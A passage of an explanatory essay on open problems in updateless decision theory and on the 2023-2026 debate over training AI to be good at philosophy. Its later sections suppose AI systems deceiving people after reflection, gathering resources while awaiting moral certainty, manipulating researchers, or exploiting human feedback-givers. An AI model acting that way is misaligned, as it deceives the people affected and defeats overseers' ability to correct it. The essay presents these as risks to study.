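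Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never need to avoid information, unless someone is willing to harm themselves to punish it for learning. He said an updateless agent learns by reacting to news as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn whatever it likes, but said it has to decide in advance which facts its actions should depend on, and that this is where the trade-off lies. Soto's reply answers the objection, but leaves open how often the trade-off does real harm.

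Soto also doubted that very intelligent agents would simply find a way to coordinate, because better bargainers are better at cheating on agreements as well as at finding them. Similarly, a Go player who becomes more intelligent finds it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of themselves.

Another commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed that agents update on their own calculations but not on their observations. Such agents would always have a reason to think clearly and would still cooperate in the more realistic puzzles. The commenter was willing to accept that they would lose money in the version of counterfactual mugging with the digit of pi. Soto replied that there may be no sharp line between calculation and observation, and that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing early. The commenter asked for a realistic case of bargaining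 in which ignoring one's own calculations helps. Soto was short of time and suggested talking in person, so the thread doesn't show that the proposal fails in realistic cases.

*Open-minded updatelessness* deals with agents that made a commitment before conceiving of some important possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revises its prior to include the possibility and then asks which commitment the revised prior would have favoured. Soto saw this as a way to find safer partial commitments, but not to eliminate the trade-off.

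### An agent that does better by staying with CDT

Part of the case for UDT is that agents with other theories would want to switch to it. In a comment on Soto's post, Dai asked whether an agent able to adopt any decision theory would keep its own. In sophisticated choice, a standard philosophical account of planning, agents predict their own later decisions and so never make a plan they will abandon. Such an agent still seems to fail Dai's test, because before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

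In 2TDT-1CDT, a CDT agent passes for a UDT agent. The name refers to two TDT agents and one CDT agent, but UDT agents behave the same way as TDT agents in this case. Two of the three agents, chosen at random, play the prisoner's dilemma above once. All three know that one of them is a CDT agent, but the UDT agents can't tell whether they are facing it.

The CDT agent defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A UDT agent meets the other UDT agent half the time, and the two make the same choice.

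- Cooperate: ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5
- Defect: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

The UDT agents therefore cooperate. The CDT agent only meets cooperators, so it gets 5. If it became a UDT agent, all three would cooperate and it would get 3, so it has no reason to switch. The UDT agents don't want to switch either, because if one began to defect, the other would too, and their expected payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1.

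One commenter attributed this to the size of the groups. If two groups each coordinate perfectly and care only about their own members, the larger group does best by cooperating and the smaller by defecting, so the smaller group gets more. On this view, UDT agents do worse because they care about a larger group, not because of their decision theory.

Dai replied that the result is different when the numbers are reversed. A lone UDT agent among two CDT agents defects like everyone else, and all three get 1. Dai also denied that such agents care about each other, since one would attack another if it could do so without bad consequences for itself. The commenter answered by imagining an agent that has just woken up and whose utility function is in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, it could commit to cooperating with every agent in the same position, and it would then not kill another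 such agent in its sleep to steal five dollars. This explains how something like care could follow from a decision theory, but it requires the agent to choose with much less knowledge than the prior in Dai's examples gives it.

Another commenter did not think the case was a serious problem for UDT, because you always benefit when others believe that their choices are correlated with yours and you know they aren't, just as you would benefit from being the only person who knows how to get away with cheating. When someone else described the CDT agent's advantage as a trick, Dai answered that nobody is being fooled, since the UDT agents in the example know that they have an even chance of meeting the CDT agent and still cooperate. Dai was puzzled that a CDT agent may have good reason not to become more like UDT, which removes a major argument in UDT's favour.

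The UDT agents might also refuse to cooperate so as to discourage anyone from being a CDT agent. That could deter someone who chooses a decision theory for its advantages, but not an agent that has CDT because of a random mutation.

Another reply was that the CDT agent benefits from being able to choose differently from everyone else, and that a UDT agent with slightly unusual source code might do the same. Dai said the general hope was that UDT agents would cooperate despite such differences. Otherwise, the claim that they cooperate with each other would be false, or would be true only of identical programs and so have little practical use. Much of the original case for UDT depends on this hope, but nobody in the discussion could show that the agents' decisions would be correlated strongly enough.

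### Kosoy's claim that the problems are yielding

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher and doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, disagreed that the problems were wide open. Her programme, infra-Bayesianism, is a theory of agents that may be too small to describe the world they live in. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions, instead of the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent holds, and chooses the act with the best worst case across the set.

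Kosoy's answer to 2TDT-1CDT was a process called haggling, played out over a repeated game. Each agent starts with its most optimistic hypothesis about what it can get, and lowers its demands each time a hypothesis fails. Two similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma both begin by defecting, find that neither can exploit the other, and gradually settle on cooperation. In Dai's three-player game, identical hagglers all cooperate. If one haggler lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may end up defecting while they cooperate. A CDT agent could therefore become a stubborn haggler and do no worse than before, which would remove Dai's puzzle.

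Kosoy also argued that no theory can win every contest. Any sensible agent playing Chicken swerves for a rock that always goes straight. If an ideal theory gave one definite outcome in every game, two agents following it would have to treat each other alike, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The rock would then do better against such an agent than another follower of the theory would. Dai did not find the rock comparable, because it is not a decision theory that anyone could recommend.

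While answering Dai, Kosoy realised that some of her earlier claims were wrong, and she apologised for sharing a half-baked idea. Haggling does not always reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a write-up of her idea, gives an example. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their requests are 3, 3 and 1, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they each get 2 and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. All three start by asking for 3 and lower their requests at about the same rate, so they end up with 2, 2 and 0, although 3, 3 and 1 would have been better for everyone.

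Kosoy, who had supervised the write-up, later reviewed it and called the argument for haggling pretty informal. She said it was not yet a rigorous conjecture, let alone a proof, and that "the jury is still very much out".

Kosoy linked the problems about indexical values, anthropic reasoning and source code to another part of her programme, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's values concern which computations are running in the universe. She compared indexical values to impatience, which makes a person's earlier and later selves disagree about what to do. Rational agents should negotiate such disagreements, whether the selves exist at different times or at the same time. This describes what a rational agent would end up with, but someone who wants to stay selfish may ask why they should negotiate.

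The main obstacle was a technical condition called monotonicity, which had bizarre consequences. If a selfish agent had several copies, only the best-off one would count. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the condition with new definitions based on Kosoy's mathematics, so a selfish agent with several copies can now have many other kinds of values. This is progress on a difficulty that Dai had mentioned. But Kosoy had warned in 2023 that if a repair allowed arbitrary values, anthropic reasoning might once again come down to preference, the result that had left Dai dissatisfied. The theory also still lacks an account of how such agents learn, which the paper calls the biggest remaining hole.

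Kosoy granted that the problems were open, but thought that progress since 2009 had strengthened the case for UDT. She thought none of the old formal versions was right, but that the intuition behind them and many of their recommendations were largely justified. Dai found her account of 2TDT-1CDT plausible if the mathematics worked out, but wanted to know how an agent should choose its prior, and said that "it's subjective" would be a pretty unsatisfying answer. Kosoy replied that the choice is subjective within limits. She said that an agent tends to do well in the worlds its prior makes likely, and that no prior is best in every world. She asked what was still missing.

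### From unsolved problems to metaphilosophy

Dai's post describes the seven problems as the ones Dai had been working on, or hoping others would solve, before mostly leaving decision theory for metaphilosophy. It gives no argument for the change. Dai comes closest to giving one in the exchange with Kosoy under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. In Dai's experience, even when an approach to a philosophical question looks "a stone's throw away" from a final solution, new problems appear and the solution turns out to be still far off. Dai offered this as a reason to be sceptical of Kosoy's programme, but admitted that such scepticism had once backfired spectacularly, when Dai paid little attention to a message from Satoshi, the creator of Bitcoin.

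The remark suggests more broadly that if promising answers keep turning out to be incomplete, people may lack a reliable way to reach or recognise final answers, and should study that failing directly. But seven open problems are weak evidence of such a failing, because they could also have other explanations.

Few people have worked on UDT. Dai never wrote it up as an academic paper, and Kosoy came up with both the haggling idea and the mathematics that removed monotonicity. If the problems are open because so few people have tried to solve them, the remedy is to recruit more decision theorists.

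Perhaps researchers have also had too little time. Dai's 2023 post came only 14 years after UDT, and the monotonicity condition was removed 19 months after Kosoy called it a serious obstacle. Patience is reasonable if nothing urgent depends on the answers, but less so if, as Dai worries, technology will advance faster than philosophy can.

There may also be no single best theory to find. One commenter drew this conclusion from 2TDT-1CDT, and another took the length of the debate as evidence for it. Kosoy's view of priors and Soto's remark that there is no objective criterion for decision theories also suggest it. In that case, the search would have taken so long because the question was mistaken, not because people lacked philosophical skill. But people would still need a way to distinguish a question with no answer from one they have failed to answer, and they can't do that from the length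 of a debate.

Dai's observation that new problems keep appearing is better evidence than the number of open problems, because a shortage of researchers would explain slow work on a fixed list more easily than a growing list. Successful sciences also keep finding new questions, but they settle old ones along the way. Kosoy's programme settles some too. For example, a proof can show that a new definition removes monotonicity, and everyone can check it. But that kind of proof can't settle whether "it's subjective" is an acceptable answer to where priors come from. More decision theorists would probably produce more checkable results, but Dai and Kosoy would still need a way to settle the question about priors, and the history of UDT gives no reason to think that work on metaphilosophy will produce one quickly.

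## Whether AI can be made good at philosophy: the debate from 2023 to 2026

Dai published *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* in September 2023, the same month as the post on UDT's open problems. It presents the move to metaphilosophy as the latest of several similar steps. Dai became interested in science at about 10, and at about 15 in why the scientific method works. By 20, Bayesian probability and the universal prior looked like an elegant answer, but they led to puzzles about copying and forgetting. Dai then looked for the source of probability theory in decision theory, and for the source of decision theory in whatever philosophers do when they do philosophy. By 45, Dai was making little progress working alone on that last question, and wondered why almost nobody else was studying it.

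### Why so few people work on metaphilosophy

Dai estimated that each step had lost 90 to 99 percent of the people who had come that far. The post lists five steps, so even a 90 percent loss at each would leave only one person in 100,000, which partly explains why Dai found so few others on the same path. A commenter guessed that a few hundred people a year do follow this path, become philosophy graduate students, and end up contributing to a sub-field because they can't answer everything.

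Anyone who wants AI to go well also has a practical reason to care about its philosophical competence, the ability to reach right or reasonable answers to questions with no established method for answering them. Dai described the positions of four unnamed people. The first expected the first advanced AI to gain a big lead and quickly make software copies of human minds, which could then do the philosophy. The second had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to discuss it. The third kept the problem at the back of their mind while working on other things. The fourth thought it was important and neglected but felt better suited to working on making AI do what its users intend.

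Philosophers have found more work in AI since then. Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026), in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, reported that a growing number of AI labs were recruiting philosophers. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reported that the London School of Economics received $5.3 million for a group that will study the challenges of advanced AI. The group's topics include value and rational choice. However, philosophers who work at AI labs don't necessarily study how philosophy works.

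### Objections to the project

One commenter had reached metaphilosophy by the same route as Dai and later turned back. This commenter thought the concept hopelessly broad, since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it by definition. It is this broad because *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* defines philosophical questions as those that lack an established method. Such questions can come from any subject and may have nothing else in common, so there might be no single skill for an AI to learn. Another commenter wanted a narrower scope, and suggested starting with some interesting questions and seeing later whether they form a natural group.

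The commenter who had come back down also complained that philosophy gets too little feedback from reality, since people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning and do best when they quickly find out where they are wrong. Physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence about fundamental questions, and the commenter thought people interested in philosophy should do something comparable, such as founding a company. Dai found this hard to understand and asked which philosophical questions a company would help answer.

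Another commenter had a better version of the idea, in which people learn rules of thumb in areas with feedback and then try them on philosophical problems, where some happen to work. One example is the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The idea comes from gambling, and philosophers use it to argue that a rational person's beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Dai could not identify any such rule behind UDT, except perhaps that computer science is cool and worth applying to philosophy, which is too vague to teach an AI much. The Dutch book shows that practice can contribute to decision theory. But nobody has met Omega, and the commenter concluded that philosophers run a growing risk of error when they go far beyond what experience has tested. This conclusion is an objection to Dai, but it is equally a reason for caution about AI philosophy.

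There may also be no right way to do philosophy, just as there may be no right preferences. Dai had considered this possibility and wished more people would study it. A commenter pointed out that it might make the work more urgent. If there is no right method for an AI to discover, people need to decide which methods they endorse before they hand philosophy over to machines, because an AI with different starting points could reason well and still reach conclusions they would hate.

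The last main objection was that metaphilosophy could wait. The commenter expected humanity to die unless it made very rapid progress on regulation and AI safety. Dai answered that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. Dai was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that is aligned only in a narrow technical sense. The commenter thought such outcomes extremely unlikely and expected ordinary decent values to prevent most of them. Dai also chose to study metaphilosophy because it seemed less likely to do harm than any other work on AI that Dai could do.

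### People who cannot recognise good philosophy

Large language models had turned out to be good at a surprising range of tasks, and a commenter asked Dai why philosophy should be any different. Dai wasn't sure it would be, but thought it very risky to assume it wouldn't. A model might learn good philosophy from its training text and then lose it when developers train it to produce answers that users like. Even if the ability survives, users have to know which philosophers to ask the model to imitate, and Dai doubted they would, because people often can't recognise good philosophy.

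Dai's evidence was the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers. This is a poor example because two-boxing is only a mistake if one-boxing is right, and a causal decision theorist could make the same point by citing the popularity of one-boxing on LessWrong. But the disagreement itself is enough for Dai's purpose. Either at least one of the two groups has failed for decades to recognise the better argument, or the question has no right answer and neither group has noticed.

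Another commenter thought these worries were all part of the ordinary problem of getting AI to do what its users intend. If told to maximise ethical goodness, an AI that follows its user's intention will try to find out what the user meant, improve its philosophy if that is weak, and avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. This would work if the AI could tell that its philosophy was weak, an ability Dai doubts people have.

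### Whether philosophy is just another science

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post of April 2026, describes a view on which AI should have no special trouble with philosophy. Williamson, formerly the Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. To a supposed difference between philosophy and the sciences, he usually replies that it misdescribes one or the other, or that it is minor.

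If this is right, an AI that can use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy, since the two overlap heavily. Williamson also thinks that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, not through a few visionaries. Many copies of an AI could therefore work on small problems at the same time. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) similarly expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research and the discipline to become capital-intensive.

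Dai had written in June 2023 that people understand science much better than philosophy and seem to use different methods for the two, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. The first reply to the April post turned this into a challenge: mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, but there is "nothing even remotely like them for philosophy".

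Solomonoff induction is an idealised rule for learning from data, and it uses the universal prior. Write the data as a string of 0s and 1s. Consider every program whose output begins with that string, and give a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that the next digit is 1 is then

(total weight of the matching programs that print 1 next) ÷ (total weight of all matching programs that print another digit).

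Suppose only two programs match, one 20 bits long and one 23 bits long. The shorter one has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so if it prints 1 next and the longer one prints 0, the probability of a 1 is 8/9. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but the rule's predictions become accurate for any data that a program could have produced. It therefore gives scientists an imperfect standard for ideal learning from evidence.

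Philosophy has no such standard, but it's less clear that AI needs one. Mathematicians proved theorems for two thousand years before anyone formalised logic, and scientists had no Solomonoff induction until the 1960s, but they had proofs and experiments to expose their mistakes. Another commenter on the post thought philosophy differs because its contradictions are harder to notice and its claims can't be tested against reality, so people easily get stuck in wrong answers. The post's author thought, without much confidence, that Dai was more likely to be right than Williamson.

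### Three proposals for training an AI philosopher

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Adelstein is more confident that AIs will at least get closer to those answers than humans do. Adelstein argues that philosophy could move quickly once there are many capable AIs, because it needs no laboratory, and that humans already seem to know things they can't verify, such as that galaxies too far away to see still exist.

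The simplest hope is that AIs will become good at philosophy by default. Evolution didn't select people for solving Newcomb's problem, but it produced a general ability to reason that they can apply to the problem. Building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might also produce such an ability. *Towards the operationalization of philosophy and wisdom* also argues that AIs at or above the human level would be philosophical. Adelstein admits that better reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs more consistent. A consistent causal decision theorist and a consistent evidential one will still choose differently in Newcomb's problem, because they start from different ideas of what makes a choice good.

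Adelstein's "escalating ladder" relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to write. Most philosophers can tell that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, was better than they are. So human philosophers would grade AIs and train some that are slightly better than themselves. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with its conclusions.

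Experts do not always keep these two things apart. Schwarz found serious faults in FDT, while many people on LessWrong considered it a breakthrough. A ladder that began with Schwarz might reward different kinds of reasoning from the first round than one that began with Yudkowsky, and later graders would learn from the earlier ones. Adelstein proposes training several lines of AIs and trusting the answers they converge on. This helps only if the lines make independent mistakes, which they may not do if they all learned from the same human writing.

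Language models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output. People can notice and correct this bias where they can check the answers, but it would be harder to catch in philosophy. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, was sceptical that AIs can evaluate their successors as reliably as the ladder requires.

Adelstein thinks the most promising plan is Carl Shulman's. Developers would train several superintelligences with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best.

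This avoids asking people to judge philosophy directly, but Newcomb's problem suggests a limit. An AI that favours CDT and one that favours EDT can agree on how accurate the predictor is and how much money each kind of player wins. They disagree only about which choice is rational, and no forecast can test that. The developers could score the AIs by their winnings, but that would assume winnings are the right test of rationality, which Schwarz denies. Shulman's plan would still help if good forecasters also tend to be good philosophers. Adelstein accepts that they may not, since the right intuitions might matter more in ethics than general reasoning skill.

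### Carlsmith's distinction between ability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks advanced AIs will probably be able to do good philosophy eventually. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity, he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. People use philosophy to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and AIs will face many cases that no human has met. There may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, so Carlsmith wants AIs to extend them in ways that humans would endorse on reflection.

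The clearest example is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is wrong, but they disagree about emotional rhetoric. A very capable AI will be able to predict how a person will respond to almost anything it says, so it will constantly have to decide which ways of influencing people are acceptable. Often it can't just ask the person, because the situation is too complicated to explain or there is no time. The person's answer may also depend on how the AI words the question, in which case asking could itself be manipulation.

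Carlsmith doesn't think humans have to solve philosophy, or even know how they would solve it, before building such AIs. People can see that lying about one's motives and killing people are bad without any subtle analysis. Developers could therefore start with AIs that avoid obvious disasters and use them to help with the harder questions. Manipulation is an awkward exception, because the AIs that help with the research will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers.

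For the harder questions, Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of excellent human reasoning, especially by people facing real new cases, and studying how AIs change their views when they reflect. He also recommends scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. But he accepts that philosophy may be harder to grade than other work that experiments can't test directly. A forecaster's short-term predictions provide some evidence about how reliable the long-term ones are, but philosophers, particularly in ethics, never get that kind of feedback.

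Dai replied that the essay underemphasized the difficulties. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and a very capable AI could learn to exploit the weaknesses of the people giving it. Published results on scalable oversight seemed underwhelming to Dai, even outside philosophy. Dai also asked whose philosophy an AI should copy. Philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, so AIs that reproduce the whole range of human philosophy would reproduce its mistakes. But if developers choose one tradition, they impose it on everyone else without consent.

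Dai worried most that by the time AIs had overtaken humans in most areas but lagged behind in philosophy, it might be too late to stop. Dai later saw a narrow way out, in which the AIs themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand the implications. Dai expected them to lack this strategic competence by default too, but thought it might be somewhat easier to fix than their philosophy. In June 2026, Dai and Moorhouse discussed for Forethought whether the wisdom of the leading AIs must fall dangerously far behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

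A philosophically competent AI might bring a different danger. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that such an AI could not be sure that the values it would reach on reflection match those of any human. It would be very uncertain about morality, so it might gather resources that would be useful under any moral view and wait until it had solved moral philosophy. Carlsmith mentions a similar case, in which an AI committed to honesty decides after reflection that honesty matters less than it thought, and begins to deceive people. People would therefore still need to be able to correct an AI that was good at philosophy.

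### What tests of AI philosophy can measure

Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. Some tested capability and had answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case. Others tested attitudes, such as whether to take one box or two. The more capable models of that time also tended to give answers more favourable to EDT. This doesn't show that EDT is right, since most human decision theorists, who presumably do well on the capability questions, favour two-boxing.

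Judgements of more open-ended philosophical work depend heavily on the judge. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues of 16 philosophy scholars, who assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions and gave interviews about AI. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their standard because AI had met it, or the AI's answers may have helped them see what had been missing. Sixteen people are too few to support a general conclusion, but it is hard to measure the models' improvement with a standard that shifts as they improve.

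Adelstein's impression is that current models do philosophy better than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students. Peer review isn't a much firmer measure. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that journals have published articles written by AI, but AI has also written some of the referee reports.

In mathematics, a result can be convincing even if it is terribly written. OpenAI released 337 results on open problems in October 2026. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz calling them "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", though she still thought there was a lot to learn from them. Mathematicians can also formalize a proof and have Lean, a proof-checking program, verify every step, so they don't have to rely on how well anyone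 has explained it.

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are trying to bring some of this rigour to philosophy. Clay's *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026) describes their prototype, Pensatura, which coordinates AI tasks that develop arguments and look for objections. It records each argument's premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion, and it uses Lean to check arguments that someone has formalised.

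Such a system could check a familiar argument against CDT. The argument's premises are that a correct decision theory never gives its followers a reason to abandon it, and that CDT sometimes does. Lean could quickly confirm that if both premises are true, CDT is not correct. But a defender of CDT can accept the logic and reject the first premise, and no proof checker can determine whether they are right to reject it.
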